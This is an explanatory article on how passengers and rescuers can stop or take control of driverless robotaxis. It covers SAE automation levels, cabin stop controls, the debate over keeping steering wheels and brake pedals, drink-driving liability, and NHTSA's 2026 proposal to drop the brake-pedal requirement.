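# Emergency stops and manual brakes in driverless cars, and the passengers who cannot reach them

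## How a driverless car is controlled and what a passenger can ask of it

A driverless car is a road vehicle driven entirely by an automated driving system (ADS), a combination of hardware and software, without anyone having to watch it or stand ready to take over. Most driverless cars now on public roads are robotaxis, which companies manage in fleets and passengers hail through a phone app and pay to ride in. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

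A passenger who wants a robotaxi to stop has no driver to tell, so they depend on the controls its designers put within reach. Some cars still have a steering wheel and a brake pedal, which riders are not allowed to touch. Others have neither, and offer a button, a screen, a door lever and a line to a support centre.

### Who is driving

The usual scale for driving automation comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standards document from SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers. Its levels run from 0 to 5 and differ mainly in what they leave for a person to do. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but a driver watches the road and corrects its mistakes. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), sold to owners of its ordinary cars, works this way. At Level 3, the system does all the driving in limited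 conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. The person can stop watching the road but has to take over promptly when an alert sounds or something on the car obviously breaks.

A Level 4 system works only within set limits, which may concern place, weather, speed or type of road. If it reaches a limit or develops a fault, it stops the car without human help. A Level 5 system would also handle its own faults, and it would work on any road that a human driver could manage. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) that nobody sells a Level 5 car. Robotaxis without a driver are Level 4, and Tesla gives its Cybercab that label in the *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026), written for firefighters and other rescuers.

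The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most for cabin design. A Level 2 or Level 3 car relies on a person to supervise or step in, so it needs a driver's seat, a steering wheel and pedals. The Congressional Research Service points out that all of these may become unnecessary at Level 4, though whether a maker should remove them is a separate question.

The same step changes what happens when the person inside wants the automation to stop driving. Under SAE International's definitions, systems up to Level 3 disengage immediately on request. A driver who presses the brake in a Level 2 car overrides the system, which means replacing or cancelling what it is doing. At Levels 4 and 5, the ADS may delay disengaging until the car has reached a stable stop or a driver has taken over the driving. Nobody can take over in a robotaxi with no usable driver's seat, so the person inside can only ask it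 to stop.

### Why the person inside is a passenger

SAE International defines a passenger as a user in the vehicle with no role in operating it. The definition applies in any seat, so someone behind the wheel of a car with a Level 4 motorway feature is a passenger while that feature is driving. That person may even be asleep when the motorway ends, because the ADS will then stop the car by itself. Robotaxi passengers are even further from being drivers, since the service is supposed to work for people who have no licence, have been drinking or cannot see the road.

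The legal position is less uniform. SAE International describes its roles as technical and warns that words such as "driver" and "operator" may have other meanings in statutes. For robotaxis, though, the company holds the permission to run the car. By early September, for example, Texas had authorised Tesla to operate 314 driverless vehicles for paid rides, as Ewing (2026) reported in *Tesla begins offering rides in a car without a steering wheel*. The fleet's staff also normally answer to the police and the emergency services for a car in use.

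Waymo lets riders use the screens and the seat and window controls but puts everything else off-limits, according to *In-car features*, its help page for riders. A rider who grabs the wheel breaks these rules and does not become the driver. Waymo designed the car to respond by coming to a safe stop and alerting its support staff, InsideEVs reports in *‘Resisting The Urge’*.

### The cabins now in service

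Driverless cars that carry paying passengers in the United States come in three layouts. By far the most common is the converted car, an ordinary model with sensors and computers added. It keeps its steering wheel and pedals, and riders mostly sit in the back. Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in 14 cities in September 2026, according to Ewing, and Avride, a smaller company, was running 344 Hyundai Ioniq 5s in Texas. Since August, Waymo has also offered a van, the Ojai, to all its riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, as Washenko (2026) reported in *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*. Zoox, which Amazon owns, uses a small box-shaped van with no driver's seat or steering wheel. Its riders sit on two benches that face each other, so some ride facing backward.

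Tesla's Cybercab has the newest layout, with two seats side by side, a large touchscreen between them, and no steering wheel or pedals. It began taking paying riders in Austin in September. By November about 573 Cybercabs were on the road there, according to International Business Times' *10 Things You Must Know About Tesla's Cybercab* (2026), although most of Tesla's roughly 1,307 registered robotaxis in Texas were still converted Model Ys. Tesla has also begun taking orders from selected private buyers, who will have no way to drive the car themselves. The first deliveries are due in December.

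The two designs without a steering wheel do not fit easily within the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), because regulators wrote most of these US rules for vehicles with a human driver. Makers certify that their own vehicles meet the standards. Zoox has federal permission to use up to 2,500 of its vans. Tesla maintains that the Cybercab meets the standards and needs no such permission.

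### Brakes and the stopped state

Every car has a parking brake and a service brake, which is the main brake used to slow and stop the car. The driver of an ordinary car works the service brake with a foot pedal, while in a driverless car the ADS sends the command electronically. Tesla's Cybercab brakes by wire, with a separate actuator at each wheel and no hydraulic system, according to BGR's *Tesla Launches Its Self-Driving Cybercab Right On Time (Sort Of)* (2026). A brake pedal in the Cybercab would also have worked by sending a signal.

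The parking brake holds a stopped car in place. In many older cars, it is worked by a hand lever between the front seats, within the front passenger's reach, and pulling the lever will also slow a moving car. Newer cars tend to have a small switch instead, or apply the brake automatically when the car shifts into Park. People who ask whether a driverless car has a "manual brake" may mean either the brake pedal or the parking brake lever.

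When a trip cannot or should not continue, the automated driving system (ADS) tries to bring the car to what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. How the car stops depends on what has gone wrong and where. It may park on the shoulder if most of its equipment still works, or stop in its lane if the fault is serious. If the main electrical supply fails, the ADS can use a backup source to reach this condition. Waymo tells riders that its cars will pull over or, if necessary, stop in the road.

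A fault, a limit or a user's request can trigger this manoeuvre. "Minimal risk" refers only to the risk of a crash, so a car stopped at the kerb can be in a minimal risk condition while its battery is on fire.

### What a passenger may have within reach

A stop control is any button, handle, screen icon or spoken command that a passenger can use to ask the automated driving system (ADS) to stop the car. Each stop control is for requesting either an emergency stop or a pull-over. A passenger may also have a steering wheel, a call button and a door release nearby.

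| Within reach | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual driving controls: steering wheel, accelerator and brake pedal | Let a person steer and brake the car | Help a rider who cannot drive, sits too far away or may not touch them |
| Emergency stop | Ask the ADS to stop at once, in the traffic lane if need be | Guarantee a safe place to stand or step out |
| Pull-over request | End the ride at the next place the ADS judges suitable | Stop the car immediately |
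| Call to remote assistance | Reach staff who can talk to the passenger, advise the car and send help | Usually, steer or brake the car |
| Door release | Open the door, even without power if the release is mechanical | Make it safe to leave a moving car |

These categories overlap in real cabins. The Cybercab has a button marked STOP between its ceiling lights. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) explains that the button asks the car to pull over, ends the ride and connects the rider to support. A rider might expect it to stop the car on the spot, but that requires pulling the door lever all the way up. Even then, a Cybercab at motorway speed might pull over instead of stopping in its lane.

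Waymo riders can ask the car to pull over through the phone app or the car's screen, and can cancel the request while the car is looking for a spot. In the Ojai, they can also ask aloud through Google's Gemini assistant, according to Android Authority's *Waymo's self-driving cars get Gemini integration* (2026).

A wheel or pedal is less useful to a passenger than it seems if the company forbids its use. A car without a wheel may still have another way for someone to drive it. The Cybercab's touchscreen can show a kind of joystick for moving the car by hand, as Jalopnik reported in *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick*. The joystick is for emergency crews, who unlock it by calling Tesla and showing a badge. Two people who found it in the cabin could not make the car move.

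Under SAE International's definition, a remote assistant gives the automated driving system (ADS) information or advice while the ADS does all the driving, though a rider who hears a human voice may assume that person can brake the car. In one of SAE's examples, a car has stopped for a large object in its lane. The assistant looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed. Steering or braking from a distance in real time counts as remote driving, a different job that needs different equipment. The support line is also not a substitute for the emergency services. Tesla tells riders in an emergency to call 911 before calling its own staff.

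Door releases are electrical, mechanical or both. The Cybercab's lever has two stages, and Tesla tells rescuers that the second works the manual door release, a mechanical handle that opens the door when the electric latch has no power or does not respond. Without power the door is heavy and will not stay up, and the window may shatter if it is closed. Tesla also designed the Cybercab to stop driving itself and park if a passenger's seat belt comes undone or a door stays open, and it tells rescuers they can use either to keep the car from moving off. Riders do not get this advice about the belt, and their instructions are to keep it fastened for the whole trip.

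### From noticing danger to leaving the car

A stop control in the cabin helps a passenger in danger only if several other steps also succeed. The passenger has to notice the danger, decide to act, and find, reach and work the right control. The car then has to respond, and the passenger has to get help or get out. Good brakes don't help a passenger who never finds the button, and someone who does stop the car may still be unable to open the door.

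In a hypothetical ride, a woman is belted in alone in the back of a converted robotaxi. The car is travelling at 30 mph, or 44 feet per second, down a city street with parked cars along both sides when a wire under the front seat starts to smoulder.

A passenger is reading when she smells smoke. The automated driving system (ADS) may not detect a problem, since the street ahead is clear and the car is driving normally. She hesitates to stop the car because the smell could be exhaust from a lorry in front, and she does not want to hold up traffic for that. Then she sees smoke rising past the headrest and decides to stop.

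To make the car pull over, she now has to touch an icon on a screen between the front seats, one menu down, which means leaning forward against her belt. Whether she can do so depends on her reach envelope, the space within which a seated, belted person can touch and work a control. Her first tap misses and the second one registers. Her response time is the time from the first wisp of smoke to that second tap, and the car travels 44 feet during each second of it.

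An emergency stop with firm braking, at about half the acceleration of gravity, would stop the car in the middle of the lane in roughly 60 feet and under three seconds. But she has asked it to pull over, and the first gap in the parked cars is a quarter of a mile away. At a steady 30 mph, the car takes 30 seconds to get there, and the smoke keeps thickening during that time.

When the car stops, a voice from support asks over the speakers whether she is all right. Waymo asks riders to stay belted in after an unexpected stop, and the only exception it mentions is an urgent need to get out after a collision. She ignores this advice, undoes the belt and tries the door. If the fire has damaged the wiring, the electric latch may not work, and she will need a mechanical handle that she has never used and may not be able to see. She also has to get out on the side away from the traffic, and the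 stop has served its purpose only once she is on the pavement, clear of the smoke and the passing cars.

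## Why steering wheels and pedals are kept or removed

The woman in the back of the hypothetical robotaxi cannot reach its steering wheel or brake pedal, and the company forbids her to touch them. Some designers argue that passengers are safer in a car without these controls, even when they sit where the driver used to sit. The strongest reasons for keeping the controls mainly concern the police officers and firefighters who have to move a driverless car when it gets stuck.

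### Google's argument for removing them

In 2015, Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, was developing a car with no steering wheel, pedals, indicator stalk or headlamp switch. That November its director, Chris Urmson, asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), to confirm that the standards allowed this. In his letter, he gave two reasons for leaving out the brake pedal (Google, 2015).

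Google argued that nobody would need a brake pedal because the automated driving system (ADS) would never get distracted, would brake with the right force as soon as it detected a need to, and could not hit the accelerator by mistake. It also argued that a working pedal would be dangerous, because an occupant could "knowingly or inadvertently" brake in a way that conflicted with the ADS's decisions. Google took the same view of a steering wheel, and even of a headlamp switch.

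A pedal that nobody needs is a waste of money. The argument that it is also a hazard is that some occupants will use working controls, on purpose or by accident, and override a choice by the ADS that would usually have been safer. Working controls will therefore cause more harm than they prevent. Occupants also lose nothing without them, since the ADS will bring the car to a safe stop if it fails.

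Some occupants probably would use the controls. The two people who found the Cybercab's on-screen joystick tried to drive with it. But grabbing the wheel of a Waymo only makes the car stop, so Google's argument applies only to controls that can override the automated system. The promised safe stop may also not be safe, since the car may stop in front of a fire engine.

The argument for removing steering wheels and pedals rests mostly on the claim that the automated driving system makes better decisions than an occupant who would override it. Google pointed to more than a million miles of automated driving in which no failure of the system had caused a crash. However, its first test cars always carried staff whose job was to switch off the automation and drive when the system was about to go wrong, so the record is not evidence of how the cars would have performed without them.

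NHTSA (2016) replied the following February. It agreed to treat the ADS as the "driver", since no occupant of Google's car could drive it, and confirmed that no federal standard expressly required a steering wheel. The brake standard was a bigger obstacle because it expressly required a foot control. NHTSA could change that only by writing a new rule, though Google could apply for an exemption in the meantime. The agency noted Google's concern that overrides could be dangerous but did not say whether it agreed. It also said that some standards might prove unnecessary for such a car, but that Google had not yet shown this. NHTSA did not propose dropping the brake pedal requirement for driverless cars until June 2026, according to Bloomberg News' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push* (2026).

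At the time of Google's letter, however, California's regulators were leaning towards requiring a steering wheel and a human driver ready to take over. Their draft rules of December 2015 required both, as the Los Angeles Times' *Who's the driver of that Google car?* (2016) reported. California wanted what *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) calls direct control, where a person can override the machine's decision. Google was offering what the paper calls indirect control, where people make sure beforehand that the machine performs well enough to trust.

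### When the occupant knows better

An ADS can drive better than the person inside on almost every mile and still be wrong when that person overrides it. People mostly reach for the controls when something looks wrong, and they are sometimes right.

Suppose passengers with working controls override the ADS 1,000 times and are mistaken 900 times. If one mistaken override in 300 injures somebody, the mistakes cause three injuries. If one justified override in 20 prevents an injury, the 100 justified overrides prevent five. The controls have then made the cars safer, even though the passengers were usually wrong. But if one mistaken override in 100 injures somebody, the mistakes cause nine injuries and Google's conclusion holds.

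In general, live controls reduce injuries only if *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *h*, where *p* is the share of overrides that are justified, *b* is the chance that a justified override prevents an injury, and *h* is the chance that a mistaken one causes an injury. Google's letter did not estimate any of these numbers.

Occupants have had good reason to distrust the ADS in some recent cases. Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles in 2026 after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, and its cars have repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, as Bloomberg News reported. In November 2025, a Waymo carrying a passenger drove into the middle of a police standoff in Los Angeles at about 3:40 a.m., according to Newser's *A Waymo Passenger Took Quite the Detour in LA* (2025). Officers were holding a suspect at gunpoint, and anyone looking out of the window could have seen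 that the car should not go there.

The ADS may also have no information about a danger inside the car, such as smoke from under a seat or a passenger's chest pain, because its task is to plan a route through traffic. In other cases, the ADS has stopped working, or has stopped the car because it cannot find a way forward, so there is no decision left to override.

In nearly all of these cases the passenger needs the car to slow down or stop, and does not need to steer it. A mistaken stop can leave the car in a traffic lane, where another vehicle may hit it from behind, but a mistaken swerve can put it straight into the path of someone the passenger has not seen. Google treated the pedal and the wheel alike, but its argument is much stronger against the wheel. Occupants sometimes know better, which is a reason to give them a good stop control, provided they can use it soon enough.

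### Two overrides that ended in crashes

In 2018, Waymo's test cars had two crashes of the kind Google feared, both in Mountain View, California. A trained employee was behind the wheel each time.

On 19 October, a Waymo minivan was driving itself at 21 mph in the middle lane of El Camino Real when a car on its left began to move over. The test driver took control "out of an abundance of caution" and steered into the right-hand lane, where a motorcyclist was overtaking at 28 mph. Government Technology's *In Waymo Self Driving Car Crash Human Driver Was at Fault* gives these details from the accident report Waymo filed with the state. The motorcyclist had just pulled out from behind the minivan, and the driver did not see the motorcycle before the collision, which injured the motorcyclist.

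Waymo's chief executive wrote in *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) that the ADS had been tracking both the car and the motorcycle. In a simulation of the incident, it slowed down, moved over slightly within its lane and avoided a collision. TechHQ's *Human crashes robot-driven car* objected that Waymo had released no data that would let anyone else check this. The result is plausible, since slowing down in the lane was a milder response than leaving it. But any such simulation has to assume how the other driver and the motorcyclist would have reacted.

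The other crash happened in June, when a test driver working alone appeared to doze off after about an hour on the road. He unknowingly touched the accelerator, which switched off the automation. He slept through a bell and a second audio alert, and the minivan ran into the freeway median. Nobody was hurt. Quartz's *Waymo's self-driving car crashed because its human driver fell asleep* relays this account from The Information, a technology news site that cited two unnamed people. Waymo confirmed that the driver had disengaged the automation and let the minivan drift out of its lane, according to Leftlane News' *Waymo driver falls asleep, crashes car* (2018). The company then began sending out two people on night shifts.

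These crashes are weak evidence about passengers. Both men were employees whose job was to watch the road and take over, while a passenger has no such job and usually sits in the back. An untrained passenger might steer worse than the October driver did, but might also be much less likely to take over at all. It is also impossible to tell from two crashes how many other takeovers prevented a crash. Waymo's drivers were there because the company expected that they would sometimes need to intervene.

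The June crash is better evidence about how an override should work than about whether the car should have pedals. A light touch on the accelerator gave control to a man who was asleep. That design suits a test car, where an alert driver must be able to take over at once. A robotaxi could keep the same pedal but disable it until an authorised person unlocked it. Leaving the pedal active would be dangerous because robotaxi passengers often sleep. Austin recorded 99 emergency calls about sleeping riders in Waymo's first nine months there, according to Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*.

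In the best-known crash of a self-driving test car that year, an Uber car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March. The driver had working controls, but Quartz recounts that police found she had been streaming a television show on her phone at the time. Keeping the controls does not help much if the person next to them has stopped paying attention, which a passenger has every right to do.

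### Drink-driving law

Designers may also have a legal reason to remove controls. In some US states, a person can commit a drink-driving offence without driving. In Alabama, for example, it is enough to be in "actual physical control" of a vehicle while drunk. If having a steering wheel or a button within reach counts as control, a drunk passenger taking a robotaxi home from a bar might face charges for a crash that the ADS caused.

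William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Marilyn Wolf warn in *Human Masters/Robot Servants* (2025) that merely being able to control an automated car can make a blameless occupant liable. They want engineers to include protection from such charges in the specification for any car meant to carry drunk people. They also want Congress to protect occupants and owners, much as it already protects car rental companies from liability for their customers' accidents.

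Widen thinks the problem extends to stop controls. He told Gazetteer SF, for *Robotaxis promise safety, but legal experts warn of liability risks*, that a panic button, or the option to end a Waymo ride early, gives the passenger a certain amount of control. Whether a court would agree probably depends on the wording of the state's law. Wisconsin defines driving as physical control over the "speed and direction" of a moving vehicle, according to the Wisconsin Department of Transportation (2022). Someone who turns a steering wheel plainly meets that definition, but pressing a stop button affects the speed and leaves the ADS to choose the direction.

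Removing the controls would not always protect the passenger either. Under California's vehicle code, the operator of an autonomous vehicle is the person in the driver's seat or, if nobody is sitting there, whoever "causes the autonomous technology to engage". A passenger who starts the trip might fit that description even in a car with no controls. But the state's drink-driving law applies to people who "drive", and it is unclear how the two provisions interact.

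Keeffe (2023) also argues, in *Designated Driver-Less Cars?*, that existing Georgia law supports holding intoxicated drivers of autonomous vehicles liable. *Can I Get a DUI in a Self Driving Car?*, a guide for the general public, advises people who have been drinking to avoid driverless taxis unless their state's law clearly allows the ride. It also suggests that a steering wheel might make a charge more likely even if the passenger never touches it.

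So far the danger seems theoretical. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, asked in the same piece whether the industry would wait for "some poor person to be the poster child", which suggests that he knew of no such prosecution. Waymo told Gazetteer SF that its passengers would not be responsible for injuries or damage its cars caused. That may reassure passengers worried about a lawsuit, but a company cannot promise that a prosecutor will not bring criminal charges.

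A clear statute would protect passengers from drink-driving charges better than removing the controls would. A California bill of 2026 would specify that "drive", for the purposes of drink-driving and related crimes, includes moving a vehicle with automation from Level 0 to Level 3. This implies that a Level 4 robotaxi passenger is not driving, although the wording does not expressly exclude one. The Assembly passed the bill by 74 votes to 0 before a California Senate committee analysed it. Designers who tried to remove every feature that a court might treat as a means of control would have to remove the stop button too, which would lower the passenger's risk of prosecution but make a fire more dangerous.

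### Cost and cabin space

Leaving out the wheel and pedals also makes room for people and luggage. *Next Generation Steering Device* (Xie and Lin, 2025), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, describes extra space and comfort as a main attraction for manufacturers. The Zoox van, for example, has two facing benches that would not fit around a conventional driver's seat. A car without a steering column, pedals or a steering-wheel airbag also has fewer parts to buy, install and test.

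A company that converts ordinary cars would have to pay someone to remove the wheel and pedals, then deal with safety standards that assume they are there. This probably explains why some driverless cars have wheels and others don't better than any theory about overrides does. Only Zoox and Tesla, which designed their vehicles from the start, left the wheel out. Waymo now carries passengers in cars with steering wheels, even though the project it grew out of told NHTSA that a working wheel would be a hazard.

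### Police officers and firefighters at the wheel

On 30 August 2025, a burning car started a grass fire that jumped Interstate 280 near Redwood City, California. Officers closed the road in both directions and sent stranded southbound drivers back the wrong way to the nearest exit. A Waymo with one passenger in the back seat was among the cars. It first tried to continue south, according to The Almanac's *Officer steers wayward Waymo to safety after highway fire* (2025). It then pulled onto the shoulder, apparently to get past the traffic, and had to reverse as the cars in front turned round.

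TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* reported that Waymo's remote assistance staff tried and failed to get the car out. A California Highway Patrol officer called Waymo, which authorised him to take the wheel. He drove the car the wrong way off the highway and left it in a park-and-ride lot, and Waymo later sent a tow truck.

This is a strong case for keeping a steering wheel. Under ordinary conditions, an ADS should never drive the wrong way down a highway, but here it was right to do so because the police had ordered it. A safe stop would have left the passenger on a closed road near a wildfire. The wheel helped, without the passenger having to touch it, because someone nearby could drive, had the authority to break the usual rules and knew where to go.

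TechCrunch counted at least six cases in which emergency workers had to drive a Waymo out of traffic. Bender reported in *Waymo self-driving car interrupts Harris' motorcade in San Francisco* that San Francisco police drove away a Waymo that had stopped in front of then-Vice President Kamala Harris's motorcade. In Austin in 2026, a police officer moved a Waymo that was blocking an ambulance, according to The Autopian.

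The City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) gives a larger count. By early August that year, the city's fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference by driverless cars. Some cars had blocked a fire engine or a station entrance, and a driver could have moved them. Others had come too close to firefighters or driven into the area where they were working. A steering wheel doesn't prevent that, though it may help someone remove the car afterwards.

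Even when a car has a steering wheel, rescuers may not be able to use it immediately. In June 2023, a stalled Waymo blocked a fire engine in San Francisco, and firefighters needed more than eight minutes to switch it to manual mode, with a Waymo employee on the line. SFist's *Two Stalled Waymos Gummed Up Lurie's Chinatown Inauguration Party* (2025) quotes the fire department's report on the incident. Police seem to have moved the two Waymos that stalled at the inauguration party faster, so the process may have improved.

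Moving cars by hand also works badly when many of them stop at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymos stopped short of intersections and others in the middle of them, and the company suspended its service until the next afternoon. Local News Matters reported that more than 1,500 cars were immobilised. If each had taken eight minutes to switch to manual mode, freeing them all would have taken more than 200 hours of work, on a night when the emergency services were already busy.

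Officials have begun to object to emergency crews having to move driverless cars at all. Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, has complained that emergency workers are becoming a roadside assistance service for robotaxis, according to Landymore. Jonathan Morrison, who runs NHTSA, told Bloomberg News that crews arriving at an emergency do not bring extra people to drive cars away. He wants the companies to keep their cars out of the way. That is the better solution if they can manage it, but until they do, crews need some way to move a car that blocks their path.

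### A steering device for rescuers only

Controls that only rescuers can unlock would meet the fire crew's needs while addressing Google's worry about passengers. Xie and Lin designed such controls for a 2035 robotaxi, working with the car safety supplier Autoliv. The firefighters they interviewed wanted to take control on the spot without depending on the robotaxi company. They considered pushing and winching limited alternatives, and they worried that every manufacturer would put its controls in a different place, as already happens with the high-voltage parts of electric cars.

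Xie and Lin's device, HALOGRIP, is a U-shaped handle built visibly into the dashboard. A rescuer scans an identity card on the pillar beside the door to unlock the car, then scans it again on the steering unit to activate and deploy the handle. Turning the handle steers the car. Tilting it forward accelerates, tilting it back slows or reverses the car, and holding it upright keeps the car still. There are no pedals, and the car cannot go faster than 15 km/h (about 9 mph).

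Xie and Lin also found that firefighters working on the ground preferred a stuck car to drive away, while commanding officers preferred it to stay put. The two designers concluded that crews need both a way to freeze the car and a way to send it off by itself. One of these commands might have been enough in many of the San Francisco incidents, without anyone getting into the car.

The device would avoid some of the delay in phoning the company, and a sleeping or frightened passenger could not set it off. It is still a student concept, unproven in a real emergency, and Xie and Lin leave real-world testing to future work. Tests would need to cover the tilting, because a driver's body moves forward when a car brakes, and pushing this handle forward means "accelerate". The device's speed limit would make such mistakes less dangerous, and it suits a car that has to clear a junction. At that speed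 on Interstate 280, however, the officer would have needed more than six minutes to drive each mile to the exit.

The Cybercab's joystick is also reserved for emergency crews, but they have to call Tesla first. The firefighters in Xie and Lin's interviews wanted to avoid that dependence on the company.

### What passengers mean by control

Some people feel safer with a wheel in the car. Isaiah Narciso, a driver who filmed the Waymo on Interstate 280, told The Almanac that being a passenger with no way to take the wheel would have been "a traumatic experience". In Xie and Lin's research, some members of the public liked a futuristic interior, while others saw the lack of clear manual controls as a safety risk that might put them off riding.

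Companies have a commercial reason to reassure passengers, since nervous people will not book rides. But a wheel that passengers may not touch can reassure them only by misleading them. Narciso's imagined passenger would not have been allowed to use the wheel in front of him, and to reach it he would have had to climb into the front seat while the car was still trying to move.

Control can also mean having a say in where the car goes. *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025) examined what blind and low-vision people wanted from fully automated cars. Participants wanted to take part in the larger decisions throughout the ride, rather than make a single choice at the start, and did not describe control as manual driving. One participant wanted to be able to ask for another route if the car reported an accident ahead.

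People who cannot see the road were unlikely to ask for a steering wheel, so sighted passengers may well answer differently. But robotaxis are supposed to serve people who cannot drive, and a wheel gives those passengers no control. With or without a wheel, a car would give them some control if it told them what was happening and let them change the route or ask to stop.

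## Brake pedals, parking brakes and what the law requires

In the United States, a car must have a brake pedal, but no federal standard requires a driverless car to have a control that lets passengers request a stop. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping the pedal requirement for cars that a human cannot drive, which would leave manufacturers to decide on any replacement. Tesla's Cybercab already carries paying passengers without a pedal, and the agency is investigating how the company certified it.

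### How the parking brake became an emergency brake

For much of the twentieth century, the brake pedal in most cars pushed fluid through a single set of pipes, so one leak could disable all four brakes. The driver's one other way to slow down was the parking brake, whose lever pulled cables or rods that pressed the linings against the drums of the rear wheels. It worked without fluid, so people also called it the emergency brake.

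Carmakers later divided the brake pipes into two circuits, so that a leak in one would leave the other working. Drivers then needed a second brake much less.

The lever is still the only brake a front passenger can work. If the driver faints, the passenger can pull the lever while holding in the button at its end, which lets them ease it off if the wheels start to slide. A hard yank can lock the rear wheels and spin the car. Because the lever brakes only the rear wheels, the car takes longer to stop than with the pedal. If a steady pull slows the car at three-tenths of the acceleration of gravity, it will stop from 30 mph in about 100 feet, compared with roughly 60 feet for firm braking on all four wheels.

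Most new cars have a switch instead of a parking brake lever, and an electric motor clamps the rear brakes. The switch's effect at speed depends on the model, and the owner's manual is the best guide. In many cars, a quick tap only sets off a warning, while pulling and holding the switch makes the car brake until the person lets go. The car then usually applies its ordinary hydraulic brakes to all four wheels and keeps the wheels from locking. That makes a held switch a better emergency brake than the old lever, provided the hydraulic brakes still work. A front passenger can reach the switch if it is on the centre console, but some makers put it on the far side of the steering wheel.

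In a converted robotaxi, a rider in the back would have to lean between the front seats to reach the switch, and Waymo's rules forbid touching it. The car's response would depend on how its designers connected the switch to the automated driving system (ADS).

### What the standard requires now

The brakes of American cars and light trucks must meet FMVSS No. 135, which NHTSA published in 1995 on the assumption that every vehicle would have a human driver. *OMB Approves NHTSA FMVSS 135 ADS NPMR* (2026) quotes the standard's clause on the main brake: "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control". The parking brake needs a hand or foot control, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), so a lever or a switch is enough.

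These requirements are for the driver's benefit. Front passengers could reach the hand lever only because many makers put it between the seats, which no rule required.

NHTSA took ten years after its reply to Google to propose changing the foot-control rule. It published a notice in the Federal Register (2019) about cars that only an ADS can drive and that have no steering wheel, pedals or gear selector. In 2022, it revised 13 standards on protecting people in crashes and added the definition that the brake proposal now relies on. The delay hurt companies. General Motors stopped work in 2024 on the Origin, a driverless van, partly because it could not tell how regulators would treat its lack of manual controls, Transport Topics reported.

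### Which cars the proposal exempts

The proposal of 26 June 2026 would require a brake pedal, and a hand or foot control for the parking brake, only in vehicles with "manually operated driving controls". A related proposal in the Federal Register defines these as controls an occupant uses for "real-time, sustained, manual manipulation" of the vehicle's heading or speed. A stop button would not seem to count, since the passenger presses it once and the ADS then stops the vehicle.

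Converted robotaxis have manual controls, so nothing would change for them. NHTSA confirmed in *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* that all the existing requirements would still apply to a driverless car that keeps its manual controls. A Waymo built from an ordinary car would need a working brake pedal at the driver's seat, even when nobody sits there, but would not need a brake control for the passenger in the back.

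The Cybercab is hard to classify because rescuers can unlock an on-screen joystick and drive the car from inside, which sounds like sustained manual control by an occupant. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes the car as lacking "permanently attached, conventional manual controls", and a joystick on a touchscreen is arguably neither permanent nor conventional. But the definition does not include the words "permanently attached" or "conventional". If the joystick counted as manual control, the Cybercab would still need a pedal under the new rule. NHTSA could prevent that by exempting controls that only authorised rescuers can unlock.

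### A brake control that nobody touches

For a car with no pedal, the proposal would redefine "service brake control" as the component that turns an electronic command from the ADS into braking force, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). One example is a linear actuator, a device that pushes or pulls in a straight line, as a driver's foot would. The car's official brake control would then be inside the machinery, where no one could reach it.

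The new definition also makes it possible to test brakes that have no pedal. The current procedure specifies how hard to press the pedal. In a car without one, testers would use a control input that the manufacturer specifies, according to Automotive Testing Technology International. The car would still have to stop within 70 metres from 100 km/h (62 mph) with its brakes cold. That takes an average deceleration of a little over half the acceleration of gravity, close to the firm braking in the hypothetical robotaxi ride.

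In a car without a pedal, however, NHTSA would start measuring the distance when the electronic braking command is sent, whereas in a car with a pedal the measurement starts when force is applied to it. The agency regards the two moments as equivalent, and for testing the brakes themselves they are, because each is when the brakes receive a command.

For a passenger who wants to stop, a button in a driverless car is not equivalent to a brake pedal. A person pressing the pedal has already decided to brake, but pressing the button only requests a stop, and the ADS may wait before it sends any command to the brakes. A car could pass the 70-metre test easily and still travel a quarter of a mile after a passenger asked it to pull over. NHTSA, as quoted by Sidley, acknowledged that the proposal does not cover "whether the vehicle's brakes are actuated appropriately given a specific driving scenario".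 The agency is developing separate standards for how an ADS drives.

### Braking commands from outside the car

Systems on board the vehicle would have to activate both brakes. This would rule out a car that can brake only when someone elsewhere sends it a signal, since a lost connection would leave it unable to brake.

Because of the word "only" in the clause, a remote employee could still have a way to stop the car, as long as the car could also brake by itself. But the clause does not require remote employees to have one, so a passenger who reaches the support line cannot be sure that the person answering can stop the car.

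### A warning light for every seat

Today the brake warning light must be visible to the driver. In a car without manual controls, the proposal would require it to be visible from every seat. Some companies argued that only the automated driving system needs this information. The Drive's *Traffic Regulators Vow to Unleash ‘Innovation’ by Eliminating Robotaxi Brake Pedals* reports that NHTSA "tentatively disagrees" because it believes passengers need the warning to decide whether and how to use the vehicle.

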